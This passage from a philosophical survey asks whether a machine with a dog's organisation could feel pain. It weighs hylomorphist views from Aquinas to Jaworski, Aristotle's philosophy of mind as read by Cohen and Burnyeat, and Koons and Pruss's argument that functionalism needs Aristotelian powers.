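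Using Aquinas's rule, a hylomorphist can reply that when the chemist applies the acid to the iron, the two act by their natural powers and produce a new substance with its own form. Boyle assumed that the iron and the acid remain in the crystals, only rearranged, but classical hylomorphists deny this. Rooney (2025), in *Hylomorphism and Persons in Odd Situations*, holds that one substance cannot have other substances as parts. He says that when an oxygen atom becomes part of a molecule in someone's blood, it stops being a substance and changes its kind. The same would be true of the iron in vitriol. This reply makes artificial vitriol compatible with substantial forms, but it is not evidence for them. To answer Boyle fully, a hylomorphist would have to find something about vitriol that the combination of its particles does not explain.

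For hylomorphists of this sort, a manufactured thing has a natural form if its ingredients have lost their own forms in becoming parts of it. Some steps in making a chip might meet this condition, such as when silicon reacts with oxygen to form an insulating layer of silicon dioxide. But the silicon, silicon dioxide and metal that engineers connect to make a chip seem to remain what they were, like the vines in Feser's hammock.

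### Organisms built from parts

Synthetic biologists try to make new organisms from standard biological parts, much as engineers make machines. Coyne (2019), in *The Ethics and Ontology of Synthetic Biology*, asks what sort of thing the result would be. He calls a machine's purpose "transcendent" because it comes from a designer outside the machine, and an organism's purpose "immanent" because it belongs to the organism and originates in it.

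Following the philosopher Hans Jonas, Coyne explains this difference by metabolism. A dog turns food into its own body, so its matter is always changing while it stays the same animal. The petrol a car burns never becomes part of the car. The car is also complete when its engine is off, but a dog dies if it stops metabolising. An organism therefore has needs and acts to meet them, whereas a thermostat responds to a room's temperature without needing the room to be warm.

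Biologists currently make synthetic organisms by removing the nucleus from an existing cell and inserting selected genetic material. Such an organism maintains itself, but largely in ways that its designers chose. Coyne concludes that it has both its own purposes and its designers' purposes, and so differs in kind from both natural organisms and machines. He thinks it differs only in degree from genetically modified organisms, and he places animals bred by people on the same scale. A cell built entirely from simpler materials such as proteins, which was not yet possible when he wrote, would be further along that scale.

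These claims are hard to combine. If even selective breeding gives an animal some transcendent purpose, the line between natural organisms and other things falls somewhere between wolves and dogs. The dog in the example would then differ in kind from a wolf, but nobody would infer that its pain is not really pain.

Coyne also discusses an objection from John Basl and Ronald Sandler. They argue that natural selection has favoured the parts of an organism for their effects, just as a designer selects the parts of a machine, so the purposes of both have an outside source. Coyne answers that natural selection has no intentions and therefore designs nothing. He adds that organisms are not passive products, because they develop differently in different surroundings and alter those surroundings in ways that can affect how they and their descendants develop. His point about intentions seems right,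 but his point about passivity is less useful for telling organisms from machines, because the computer in the example also changes how it moves after its limb is damaged.

Coyne says that a cell built from scratch would still be a self-maintaining process because its parts would be living. But proteins are not alive, so this can't be the reason. A better reason is that the finished cell would metabolise, which he relies on elsewhere. He argues that a synthetic organism has interests of its own because it strives to stay in existence, whoever made it and for whatever purpose. If he is right, an animal built from scratch could feel pain in the full sense. The same account excludes computers because they have no metabolism, not because they are manufactured.

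### Autonomous systems and the forms of artefacts

For Aristotle, a natural thing contains the source of its own changes because of what it is. A wind-up toy has a spring inside it, but a person put the motion there. Cooper (2025), in *Examining Aristotle's Substance*, argues that artificial intelligence now makes the distinction between artefacts and natural substances less clear. Some AI systems act with very little human input, and xenobots, tiny robots that researchers made from frog cells, can reproduce. Cooper proposes replacing the sharp distinction with a spectrum, along which AI systems may move as they develop.

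The xenobots are a poor example because they consist of living cells. Their reproduction shows what living matter can do in an unusual arrangement and implies nothing about silicon. Aristotle also requires more than acting without help, since the toy too runs by itself once someone has wound it. A more capable machine runs for longer and handles more situations, but all its motion could still come from an arrangement that someone imposed on its parts.

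Cooper considers the objection that an AI system could never be fully autonomous, because it would have no basis for changing the final goal its creator gave it. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig calls this the "finality argument". Cooper replies that AI systems are becoming steadily more independent and that free will in a machine is at least not impossible. A simpler reply is that a dog did not choose its basic ends either, and has no basis for giving up food and safety, but hylomorphists regard these ends as the dog's own.

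Most interpreters say that, for Aristotle, artefacts have no real forms, or that their forms are accidental properties of some matter. *Conclusions* defends the opposite reading, on which a builder who makes a house brings a new thing into the world, with a substantial form of its own. The form is mainly the principle that organises the bricks and beams into one thing, though it can also be described as the function of giving shelter. It exists in the house independently of anyone's mind, even though the house would not exist without the builder.

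Houses are still not substances on this reading, because their parts don't depend on the whole for being what they are. The handle, wall and bottom of a porcelain mug, for example, are just porcelain, and would be even if they had never formed a mug. An animal's parts do depend on the animal in this way. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle says that no substance has parts actually present in it as separate things. So artefacts have some unity, which comes in degrees, but they are not substances, because being a substance is all or nothing.

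If this reading is correct, the argument that the computer does not feel pain has a false premise, because the computer has more than an accidental form. But a hylomorphist can easily repair the argument by saying that only a living substance can feel, and that the computer is not a substance because its parts remain what they were before assembly. A transistor outside a computer is still a transistor, whereas on Aristotle's view a severed paw is a paw in name only.

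### What would be in pain

If the process in the computer is pain, as the hylomorphists deny, then something must be in pain, just as something must move if there is movement. Olson (2019), in *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that philosophers have argued at length about whether computers could produce thought, but have hardly asked what would do the thinking. He believes that human beings are biological organisms, so he can say that the organism thinks in the human case, but he finds every answer awkward for a computer.

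The obvious candidate for the thinker is the machine itself, and Olson thinks it is the best one. But if a desktop computer ran a suitable program once, for an hour, a piece of metal and plastic would be intelligent for that hour and mindless for the rest of its existence. Many people would rather say that starting the program creates a thinker and erasing the data destroys it. They might also say that the thinker could move electronically to a second computer. None of this is true of a piece of hardware, which exists before and after the program runs and can't be sent as data.

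Someone might try to avoid this by saying that the thinker is a second object made of the same matter as the computer, as some philosophers say that a statue is distinct from its clay. The two objects would then be physically identical, with the same surroundings, and could even have the same history, yet only one would be conscious. Functionalists in particular should dislike this result, because the unconscious object would have every physical state that the conscious one had.

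The program is an even worse candidate. A program in the usual sense is a sequence of instructions, which exists as soon as someone thinks of it. If programs were thinkers, there could be thinkers in a world without computers. And if one program ran on two machines, and the thinker was happy in one but not in the other, the program would be both happy and not happy. Another candidate is the particular run of the program, which is a bundle of electrical events. Olson objects that events are what things do, so a bundle of events can no more think than a dance can dance. He also considers the stage of the computer's history during which the program runs. But on the theory that allows such stages to think, the whole computer also thinks during that time, so the objection to the hardware applies again.

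Perhaps only part of the machine would think. Nobody would include the keyboard, but a principle that excludes it is hard to find. Olson's best suggestion is that the thinker consists of whatever is directly involved in its thinking, which would make it a web of circuits weighing an ounce or two. By the same principle, a human being would be a web of nerve cells without hands. Worse, seeing and remembering use different parts of the brain, so the thing that saw a friend's face would not be the thing that remembered her name.

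Organisms have a better principle. Olson suggests that something is part of an organism if it is caught up in the organism's life, the process that takes in matter, builds it into the body and later expels it. A woman's hands, unlike her gloves, are parts of her because her blood feeds them. Rooney can add that all her parts depend on a single substantial form.

Olson claims only that people who believe in artificial thought must explain what the thinker is, not that they never could, so this may be less of an advantage for hylomorphists than it seems. A functionalist might say that the subject of the computer's pain is the system whose organisation makes the process a case of pain, including the limb and its sensors. They would still have to explain why this system includes the limb but not the power cable. That would be easier for a machine that continually rebuilt itself, because its parts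 would be the ones it maintained.

### Machines with souls

Hylomorphists who believe in immaterial human souls usually conclude that computers cannot think. Brian Cutter argues in *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis* (2025) that the existence of such souls does not justify confidence in that conclusion. He assumes that human beings have immaterial souls on which consciousness and thought depend, and that engineers will one day build a machine whose organisation and abilities resemble a human being's. He then argues that people should give a moderate probability, more than about a quarter, to such a machine having a soul.

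He first asks us to suppose that travellers arrive from another planet who talk, build machines and make art, but whose bodies are made of carbon-free green goo. If we have souls, it would be unreasonable to dismiss the idea that they do too. To treat the machine differently, a critic must name something souls require that the aliens have and the machine lacks. It can't be a particular material, because the aliens aren't made of ours, or functional organisation, because the machine has that.

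Cutter's other argument concerns what makes a body suitable for a soul. A human brain has internal states that track the surroundings in detail, it stores memories that help with reasoning, and it controls a body that can express subtle thoughts. A rock provides almost none of this. Its temperature follows that of the air, but a mind that depended on it for information would know very little. Cutter conjectures that any body structured to cooperate with a soul has one. He argues that a machine with human organisation would be as suitable as a human body, though he admits that a soul with free will might not suit a digital computer that always responds to the same inputs in the same way.

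Hylomorphists answer that Cutter has misunderstood what a soul is. On their view, the soul is the form of a living body, not a separate thing that joins any body able to exchange signals with it. Rooney argues that form and matter depend on the whole they compose, so there is no further question of why a particular soul goes with a particular body. Matter is suitable for a soul only if it can become one living thing. The aliens are presumably living substances with ends of their own, whereas the machine is an aggregate that serves its designers.

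Cutter anticipates this answer and asks how anyone would know that the aliens were single substances. The evidence would be that they behaved intelligently, that their parts worked together and that their abilities developed in an orderly way. A machine might provide the same evidence. He adds that a thing can have its own purposes as well as its designer's. If scientists created a dog in a laboratory only to see its ears flop, its ears would still be for hearing. This is a good reply to Tabaczek, who argued that an AI system's goals come from its engineers.

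He also imagines scientists who assemble a human embryo molecule by molecule and let it grow into an adult. Very plausibly, this person would have a soul. A hylomorphist can accept that by saying the embryo is a substance, and therefore not an artefact in the strict sense. But then the hylomorphist can't call the machine an artefact until he has shown that it is not a substance.

The arguments about evidence are strong against anyone who appeals to a thing's origin, but weaker against a hylomorphist who appeals to nutrition. The aliens presumably eat, grow and heal, and an ordinary computer does not. Cutter suggests that future machines might do something similar by taking in energy, copying their code and spreading to new hardware. A hylomorphist can answer that none of this is nutrition, but could no longer say so if engineers built a machine that made its own parts from what it took in.

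Cutter's argument is about machines with human abilities, and he takes no position on whether animals have souls. In a note, he allows that an animal's body might be suitable only for a more basic soul that lacks reason. A replica of the dog might then be suitable for whatever soul a dog has.

### Unity, powers and ends

On the hylomorphic view, a replica could be in pain only if it were a single living substance, with its own ends and with powers beyond those of its arranged parts. Whether an observer could ever establish that a replica meets these requirements depends on which one they test.

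Removing a part to see whether it stays what it was may be a poor test of unity. A transistor works equally well in another machine, which suggests that it never gave up its own nature. But surgeons also move kidneys between people, and biologists keep animal cells alive in dishes. If these parts belonged fully to an organism before they were removed, the transistor's survival is only weak evidence against the machine's unity.

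Cutter describes an experiment that could reveal powers beyond those of the parts. Researchers would put two computers in the same physical state, run the same program on both and give them identical inputs. If a soul made free choices through each machine, the outputs should sometimes differ. Suppose a researcher thinks at first that souls and no souls are equally likely. Suppose she also thinks that the outputs would certainly match without souls, and would have an even chance of matching with them. If the outputs match, the probability of souls falls from 1/2 to

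(1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.

If they differ, it rises to 1, because she has assumed that machines without souls would never differ. In practice that assumption is unsafe, since two real computers are never in exactly the same state and a stray particle can change a stored value. Matching outputs would also be weak evidence about pain, because any difference is expected to come from free will, and a dog can presumably feel pain without it. As Cutter himself points out, nobody has found events in the human brain that clearly depart from what physical causes would produce, so failing to find them in a machine would not distinguish it from us.

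Evidence about ends is easier to imagine. A machine might turn raw materials into replacements for its worn parts, as a dog does with food. It might continue after its makers had lost interest in it, and adapt in ways that no longer served their plan. Coyne expects synthetic organisms to depart from their designs like this, through mutation or by adjusting to their surroundings. If a machine did the same, it would be hard to say whose ends it was serving if not its own. Aquinas distinguished true gold from counterfeit gold by their effects. If the machine maintained itself as a dog does, and its process had all the causes and effects of a dog's pain, a follower of Aquinas could not use his method to show that the pain was counterfeit. A hylomorphist could still insist that the machine only behaved like a living thing.

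## Whether hylomorphism is itself a form of functionalism

In the 1970s, Putnam and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that Aristotle had anticipated functionalism. If they were right, a hylomorphist who relies on Aristotle cannot deny that the computer is in pain just because it is not made of flesh. Koons and Pruss argue in *Must Functionalists Be Aristotelians?* that functionalism fails unless its defenders adopt an Aristotelian account of natural powers.

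### Anger, touch and the bronze circle

In *Hylomorphism and Functionalism*, Cohen (1992) reviews the texts that support Putnam and Nussbaum. In *On the Soul*, Aristotle says that a natural scientist would define anger as the boiling of the blood around the heart, while a philosopher would define it as a desire for retaliation. The boiling blood is the matter of anger, and the desire is its form. Aristotle adds that the form must exist in some matter, so nothing without a body can be angry. But if the same desire could occur in other matter, anger is not simply boiling blood. Functionalists similarly say that pain is not simply the nerve activity that realizes it in human beings.

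Aristotle also seems to allow that the organ of the same sense can be made of different matter in different animals. In *Parts of Animals*, he says that the organ of touch is flesh or, in animals without flesh, a part "analogous to flesh". This is close to multiple realizability, although all his examples are living things.

The most discussed text is *Metaphysics* Z.11, where Aristotle asks whether the definition of a thing ever has to mention its matter. A circle can be bronze or stone, so neither belongs in the definition of a circle. Aristotle says this would be true even if every circle anyone had seen were bronze, though people would then find it harder to think of the circle apart from the bronze. He then asks whether flesh and bones, which human beings always consist of, are part of the human form. On one reading he answers that they are not, and that we think otherwise only because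 we have never met a human being made of anything else. Similarly, every animal known to feel pain has living cells, but it would not follow that living cells belong in the definition of pain.

The Greek is obscure, and on another reading Aristotle is still asking his question here. A little later he criticises Socrates the Younger for comparing animals with bronze circles, because the comparison suggests that a man could exist without his parts. Aristotle may mean that a man must consist of flesh and bones. Cohen suggests a weaker interpretation, on which a circle can exist without any perceptible matter but an animal, which moves and changes, must have material parts of some sort. In support, he points out that Aristotle then says a hand is part of a man only if it can do its work, but does not say it must be made of flesh.

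Cohen claims only that Aristotle could conceive of the human form in another material, not that he expected to find it in one. On this reading, Aristotle's way of defining mental states does not rule out pain in a computer with a dog's organisation.

### Burnyeat's reply

Myles Burnyeat, a historian of ancient philosophy at Cambridge, thought that this interpretation ignores what Aristotle believed about matter. Aristotle held that in perception a sense receives the forms of perceptible things without their matter. The historian of philosophy Richard Sorabji had taken this to describe what happens in the sense organ. On his reading, when a woman looks at a ripe tomato, the jelly in her eye turns red. This physiology is wrong, but a functionalist can replace the red jelly with whatever really happens in the eye and keep the rest of the theory.

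Burnyeat (1992), in *Is an Aristotelian Philosophy of Mind Still Credible?*, rejected Sorabji's interpretation and argued that no modern functionalist could share Aristotle's conception of the body. His argument, as Cohen reports it, runs roughly as follows:

1. For Aristotle, to perceive something is to receive its form without its matter.
2. To receive a form in this way is simply to become aware of it. Someone who notices the warmth of a stove without being heated by it becomes like the stove in form but not in matter.
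3. No further bodily process underlies this awareness. The sense organ has to be in a receptive condition, but it does not have to undergo a physical change.
4. The matter of a sense organ must therefore be capable of awareness from the start, and does not acquire awareness through some arrangement of parts that lack it.
5. Functionalists hold that mental states occur in ordinary physical matter, which is not in itself capable of awareness.
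6. Aristotle was therefore not a functionalist.

Burnyeat also concluded that Aristotle's philosophy of mind is no longer believable. Since Descartes, scientists and philosophers have thought that awareness is not part of the nature of matter, and Burnyeat saw no way to return to the older conception.

If he is right, Aristotle's theory implies that flesh can feel but a silicon computer can't, however its parts are arranged. Few hylomorphists today could accept this, because the carbon and oxygen in a dog's paw are the same as the carbon and oxygen anywhere else.

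Cohen replies that the third step does not follow from the second. Even if seeing red is not the same as a change in the eye, it may be impossible to see red without such a change. He also thinks that Aristotle's examples fit Sorabji's interpretation better. Aristotle compares a sense to wax that takes the imprint of a signet ring without the gold, and the wax physically changes shape when it does this. Aristotle also says that we can't feel the warmth of something that is only as warm as we are. Sorabji can explain this easily, because the flesh has to become warm to feel warmth, and what is already warm cannot become so. On Burnyeat's interpretation, becoming warm in the relevant sense just is perceiving warmth, so Aristotle would be saying that we fail to perceive the warmth because we fail to perceive it.

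One passage that seemed to support Sorabji probably doesn't. Aristotle asks what smelling is besides being affected by something. In an influential edition, he answers that smelling is "also" perceiving, as though awareness were added to a bodily effect. But the Greek word for "also" appears in only one manuscript, and Cohen accepts that a scribe probably inserted it while trying to correct an earlier copying mistake.

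Nussbaum and Putnam were instead willing to give up Sorabji's account, and answered Burnyeat by arguing that Aristotle might have had some other bodily process in mind. Cohen finds no evidence for another process and thinks functionalists should defend the one Sorabji describes.

In a later paper on a chapter of *On the Soul*, Burnyeat admitted that he "went too far" in denying that perceiving is an alteration in any sense. He still held that it is not ordinary alteration, in which a cold thing loses its coldness by becoming warm. Critics continued to challenge him on the bodily side of perception. Twomey (2012), in *Burnyeat on Spiritual Change*, notes that Aristotle sometimes seems to describe physiological changes that at least accompany particular acts of perceiving. The dispute remains open, and Caston, in *The Spirit and The Letter*, calls it a "set battle", with a whole book supporting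 each side.

One can reject the functionalist interpretation without accepting Burnyeat's account of perception. *The thoroughly modern Aristotle* argues that Aristotle specifically rejected the idea that a mind could move from one body to another with the same organisation. That concerns the identity of a particular mind, whereas a replica of the dog's pain need only be of the same type. But if organisation alone is not enough to transfer a mind to a new body, a hylomorphist has some reason to doubt that it is enough to produce one there.

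### Ackrill's problem

The British philosopher John Ackrill found a difficulty in Aristotle's use of matter and form that affects both interpretations. Aristotle usually explains matter and form with artefacts such as a bronze statue, whose bronze would still be bronze without the statue's shape.

To treat a dog the same way, Aristotle needs to identify some matter that has the form of a dog but could exist without it. The dog's body, the obvious candidate, does not qualify, because Aristotle holds that a dead body is a body only in name, so the dog's body cannot exist without the dog's soul. As Ackrill puts it, the body that Aristotle tells us to pick out "depends for its very identity on its being alive". Flesh and bone do not qualify either, because Aristotle says the same about them. The elements that make up flesh, which for Aristotle are earth, air, fire and water, do exist apart from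 living things, but he does not regard earth or water as even potentially alive, so they are too remote to be the matter of a dog.

This is awkward for the functionalist interpretation, which relies on the comparison with bronze. But the comparison involves two claims. The first is that the matter could exist without the form, as bronze can exist without the shape of a statue. The second is that the form could exist in different matter, as a marble statue could have the same shape. Ackrill's problem concerns the first claim, while a replica of pain depends on the second. Even if the dog's flesh could not exist without the dog's soul, some other material might support a soul of the same type. Aristotle's remarks about touch suggest that he accepted something like this among animals.

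To solve the problem, Cohen distinguishes the body from what he calls the BODY. When a dog dies, its body in Aristotle's strict sense ceases to exist, but the BODY, which looked and worked like the body, continues to exist for a while. The BODY consists of ordinary matter and is only contingently alive, just as bronze is only contingently a statue. Cohen takes the distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who did not think it rescues hylomorphism. Williams pointed out that anyone who wanted to know how the mind is related to the body must now explain how the body is related to the BODY.

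Cohen's reply to Burnyeat on this point is more persuasive. If Aristotle called a dead eye an eye only in name because living flesh is a special kind of matter, we would expect him to restrict the principle to living things. But he also applies it to saws, copper and fire, each of which is defined by what it can do. So he seems to be making a general point about functional definitions, and we don't need special living matter to explain why a blind eye is not really an eye.

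Austin (2020), in *Contemporary Hylomorphisms*, takes the opposite approach to Cohen. He accepts that an organism's matter cannot exist without its form, and thinks this is what makes the organism a single substance. He interprets matter as a set of capacities and form as the activity of exercising them. Wood in a timber yard can have the capacity to be a house without being one, but Austin argues that nothing has the capacity to be a turtle unless it is already living as one.

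On Austin's test, an ordinary computer is like a house, because all its parts may sit unassembled in a warehouse. This supports the premise that a computer has only an accidental unity, and the argument does not depend on who made the computer. But the test is less reliable for organisms than Austin suggests. A frozen embryo can resume its development when thawed, so it appears to have the capacity to live as an animal even while it is not exercising that capacity.

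Cohen has his own doubt about the functionalist interpretation. If the soul is a functional organisation, it explains what an animal does the way a plan explains how a machine works. But Aristotle also describes the soul as a cause that sets the body moving. This may be only a manner of speaking, as when someone says that a program "tells" a computer what to do, but Cohen is not convinced that all of Aristotle's remarks can be explained this way. If they can't, an engineer could copy a dog's organisation completely and still leave out something that, for Aristotle, moves the dog.

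### Jaworski on structure

Some modern hylomorphists give an account of form that sounds much closer to functionalism than Aristotle's does. In *Hylomorphism and Resurrection*, Jaworski (2013) imagines someone putting a man in a very strong bag and squashing him with a force of several tons. Nothing leaks out, so the bag contains the same physical materials as before, but it no longer contains a human being or anything that can think. Jaworski says the bag's contents have lost their structure, which he holds is a basic feature of the world that the materials do not generate. In his view, structure, rather than special ingredients, distinguishes living things from lifeless ones and things with minds from things without them.

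A functionalist could agree with much of this, but Jaworski denies that he is a functionalist. As he describes functionalism, saying that someone has a belief means only that they have some internal state that links inputs to outputs in the right way. This describes the person's physical states abstractly, without mentioning any further property. Some functionalists add that the state must have a purpose, but Jaworski thinks they still treat the mental description as an abstract description of lower-level events. He holds that a mental structure is a property in its own right and helps to explain what the organism does.

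In a later paper, *Hylomorphism and the Construct of Consciousness* (2018), Jaworski explains that a structure is not a set of causal relations among parts. Socrates can survive changes in how his organs are arranged and how they affect one another, so his structure can't consist in any particular set of these relations. Jaworski concludes that structure is something Socrates does. Socrates continually organises the materials that make him up, and he would no longer exist if he stopped.

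Experiences are activities of the same general sort. When Socrates jumps, he coordinates the powers of his legs with those of the ground. When he sees a tomato, he coordinates his eyes, brain and movements with the tomato's power to be seen. Jaworski thinks that a full description of these powers, of what the parts do and of how Socrates coordinates them would leave nothing out, not even what the tomato looks like to him. A blind reader might not be able to imagine the experience from the description, but Jaworski attributes this to the reader's unfamiliarity with seeing. He thinks it no more shows a gap in the description than failing to learn to throw a baseball from a book shows a gap in the book.

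Chalmers would ask why any experience should accompany this activity. Jaworski answers that the activity *is* the experience, and that anyone who insists on the question has already assumed that hylomorphism is false. This is a fair reply, but a functionalist could make the same one about causal organisation. Jaworski acknowledges that physicalists may be able to use similar arguments, and he does not claim in this paper to have shown that hylomorphism is true.

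Neither paper considers whether a machine with the right structure would be in pain, and their principles support different answers. If minds depend on structure and not on special ingredients, being made of silicon should not in itself rule out pain. But the computer in the example reproduces the dog's causal relations, and Jaworski denies that these are the dog's structure. An ordinary computer also does not keep itself in existence by organising its own materials. His account therefore seems to rule out pain in an ordinary computer, but to allow for it in a machine that did organise itself in this way.

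Jaworski's view has clearer implications for the duplicate of the dog that lightning produces by chance in a swamp. He accepts that if two collections of materials are physically exactly alike, and one composes an individual with a certain structure, so does the other. The duplicate therefore has the dog's structure and can feel pain, even though it has no ancestors. The computer is physically very different from the dog, so this principle does not decide its case.

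### The unexploded bomb and the idle manipulator

Koons and Pruss start with functionalism and argue that it needs Aristotle. Their target is the usual method of defining mental states by their roles, which comes from the British philosopher and logician Frank Ramsey. A functionalist begins with a complete psychological theory and replaces its mental terms with variables. Suppose, absurdly, that the whole of psychology were this: "Injury causes pain, pain causes fear and withdrawal, and fear causes flight." Replacing "pain" and "fear" gives the following **Ramsey sentence**:

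There are states *X* and *Y* such that injury causes *X*, *X* causes *Y* and withdrawal, and *Y* causes flight.

In symbols, if the theory is *T*(pain, fear), its Ramsey sentence is ∃*X* ∃*Y* *T*(*X*, *Y*). A creature is in pain if it is in a state that has the role of *X*. The sentence defines pain without using mental terms, which is what a functionalist wants. But it uses the word "causes", and Koons and Pruss ask what that word means.

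Suppose it means only that if the creature is injured, then it goes into state *X*. In elementary logic, a conditional counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. The moon never receives any of the inputs in the theory, so every such conditional is true of it. The moon would therefore have a human mind, though one that is never prompted to think about anything.

Functionalists can avoid this by using conditionals about what *would* happen. Koons and Pruss then imagine a woman wearing a bomb that would explode if she ever received a certain input while in a certain internal state, though this never happens. According to the psychological theory, anyone who received that input in that state would go into a particular further state. This is false of the woman, because she would be dead. But a bomb that never explodes does not deprive her of a mind. Ignoring causes outside the body doesn't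 help, because a fatal disease could replace the bomb.

The functionalist might add a condition that the creature survives. Koons and Pruss reply with an example adapted from Harry Frankfurt's work on free will. A manipulator has written a script for everything that will happen in a man's brain. If the man were about to depart from it, the manipulator would force his brain back. The man follows the script of his own accord, so the manipulator never intervenes. The man obviously has a mind. But whatever state he had been in a moment ago, he would now be in the state that the script prescribes, so the conditionals in the psychological theory are false of him.

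In Maudlin's machine Olympia, idle machinery makes the required conditionals true, whereas here an idle bomb or manipulator makes them false. The examples are also a problem for Chalmers's answer to Putnam, which relies on such conditionals.

A functionalist's best reply is to specify more carefully which conditionals matter. If an experimenter kept the manipulator idle and changed one part of the man's brain at a time, the other parts would respond as they would in anyone else. Intervention-based accounts of computation, such as Kanai and Ma's, already analyse systems this way. A functionalist can say that a creature has the required organisation if some set of its parts would respond correctly while everything else stayed as it actually is.

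Koons and Pruss would answer that the manipulator could be inside the brain. They imagine a disorder that makes the auditory centre monitor the other parts and stand ready to interfere. But the experimenter could hold the auditory centre's output steady too, so the functionalist's reply does not depend on whether the manipulator is inside or outside the brain. The reply would fail only if the defect were in the very cells whose organisation was in question, and then it is not so clear that the organisation is still there. The bomb and the manipulator therefore show that functionalists need more than a simple list of conditionals, but not that they have to adopt Aristotelian powers.

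### Malfunction and the source of norms

Koons and Pruss also argue from injury. People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, so their pain no longer causes them to cry out or move. No psychological theory could list the effects of every possible injury, so Koons and Pruss conclude that such a theory must describe what mental states *normally* do, and that a functionalist must explain what "normally" means.

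"Normally" can't just mean "usually", because a badly damaged part of the brain may never do what it should. It also can't mean what usually happens in systems of the same type, because the functions were supposed to define the type, and a mind might be the only one of its type. What usually happens also depends on the surroundings, and it is just as hard to say which surroundings are normal. Koons and Pruss therefore think functionalism needs a norm, a fact about what a part is *supposed* to do. They consider three possible sources for this norm.

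Some norms come from someone's intentions. A hammer is supposed to drive in nails because its makers and users intend it to. But if every mind got its norms this way, every mind would be an artefact, and its maker's mind would need an earlier maker, and so on without end. The rules of a community don't explain the norms either, because following rules already requires beliefs and intentions. And sharks have mental states even though they live alone and follow no communal rules.

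Another possible source is natural selection, as in Millikan's account of proper functions. Koons and Pruss raise several objections:

- **Reproduction.** Offspring are never exact copies of their parents, and every effect resembles its cause in some way. To distinguish real reproduction from mere resemblance, one must know which features are essential. In organisms these are mostly functions, so the account is circular.
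- **The first conscious animal.** Suppose an animal called Sim was the first to have the brain structures responsible for consciousness. They arose by mutation, so natural selection had not yet favoured them and they had no proper function. Sim would therefore not be conscious, but its offspring would be, even though they behaved in much the same way. Consciousness would then make no difference to behaviour.
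- **The grazing ground.** In an imaginary world, every animal on a planet like Earth disappears just before death and arrives in an infinite pasture, leaving a fake corpse behind. Nothing in the pasture can affect the planet. If the animals die on arrival, natural selection takes place as usual. But suppose that aliens in the pasture rescue all of them and help them to go on reproducing for ever. No animal then dies or stops reproducing, so there is no selection, and the animals on the planet have no functions and no minds. The aliens would have removed every mind from a planet that they could not affect.

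The story about the grazing ground is ingenious but not decisive. Some traits still spread faster than others on the planet, and an evolutionary functionalist could count only the reproduction that happens there. The objection about reproduction also has an answer, since biologists can ask which features of the offspring depend on the corresponding features of the parents. Sim is a more serious problem, at least for an account of felt pain. It is hard to believe that an animal feels nothing when it steps on something sharp, while its equally sensitive offspring feel pain, only because they have a parent with the same nerves.

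Koons and Pruss prefer an Aristotelian account, in which a substance is supposed to produce a certain effect in certain circumstances if its nature includes the power to do so. The woman with the bomb has the powers of a human mind whether or not she could survive using them. The nature of a man with locked-in syndrome still includes the power to cry out, although injury prevents him from using it.

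The account needs a way to tell which powers belong to a thing's nature in the relevant sense. A dog's body also has the power to grow a tumour when exposed to enough radiation, but nobody thinks it is *supposed* to. If a hylomorphist excludes this power because it is bad for the dog, the account relies on the notion of flourishing that Tugby found hard to explain independently.

A functionalist can also deny that a norm is necessary. A man with locked-in syndrome has lost most of his outputs, but his pain still distresses him, holds his attention and makes him wish that it would stop. Most of its causal role is intact, so we don't need to mention what the pain is supposed to do. We may not need a norm to say that he is in pain, although we do need one to say that he is injured. If an injury destroyed the internal connections as well, it would be much less obvious that the pain remained.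 But the functionalist then has to say how much of the role is enough, and there may be no exact answer.

### What would remain of the claim about computation

If Koons and Pruss are right, a system could perform any computation without having a mind, because the definition of a computation doesn't imply that the system is supposed to work that way. To feel pain, the system would therefore need to have a nature that included the relevant powers, as well as perform the right computation.

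The computer in the example has norms of a sort, since its engineers intended it to withdraw its limb from damage. Koons and Pruss accept that hammers have norms like this. But they think a single psychological theory must cover every mind, and the norms for a dog's pain do not come from a maker. If the computer's only norms came from its engineers, it would not satisfy the theory that the dog satisfies.

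They do not discuss computers, and their argument does not show that a machine could never have the right sort of nature. They say that a thing's powers may come from accidental natures as well as essential ones, but do not explain whether a machine's design could be such a nature. Their version of functionalism still defines a mental state by its powers to produce outputs and further states, and does not require the thing to be made of flesh. On their account, a machine that had those powers by nature would be in pain for the same reason the dog is.
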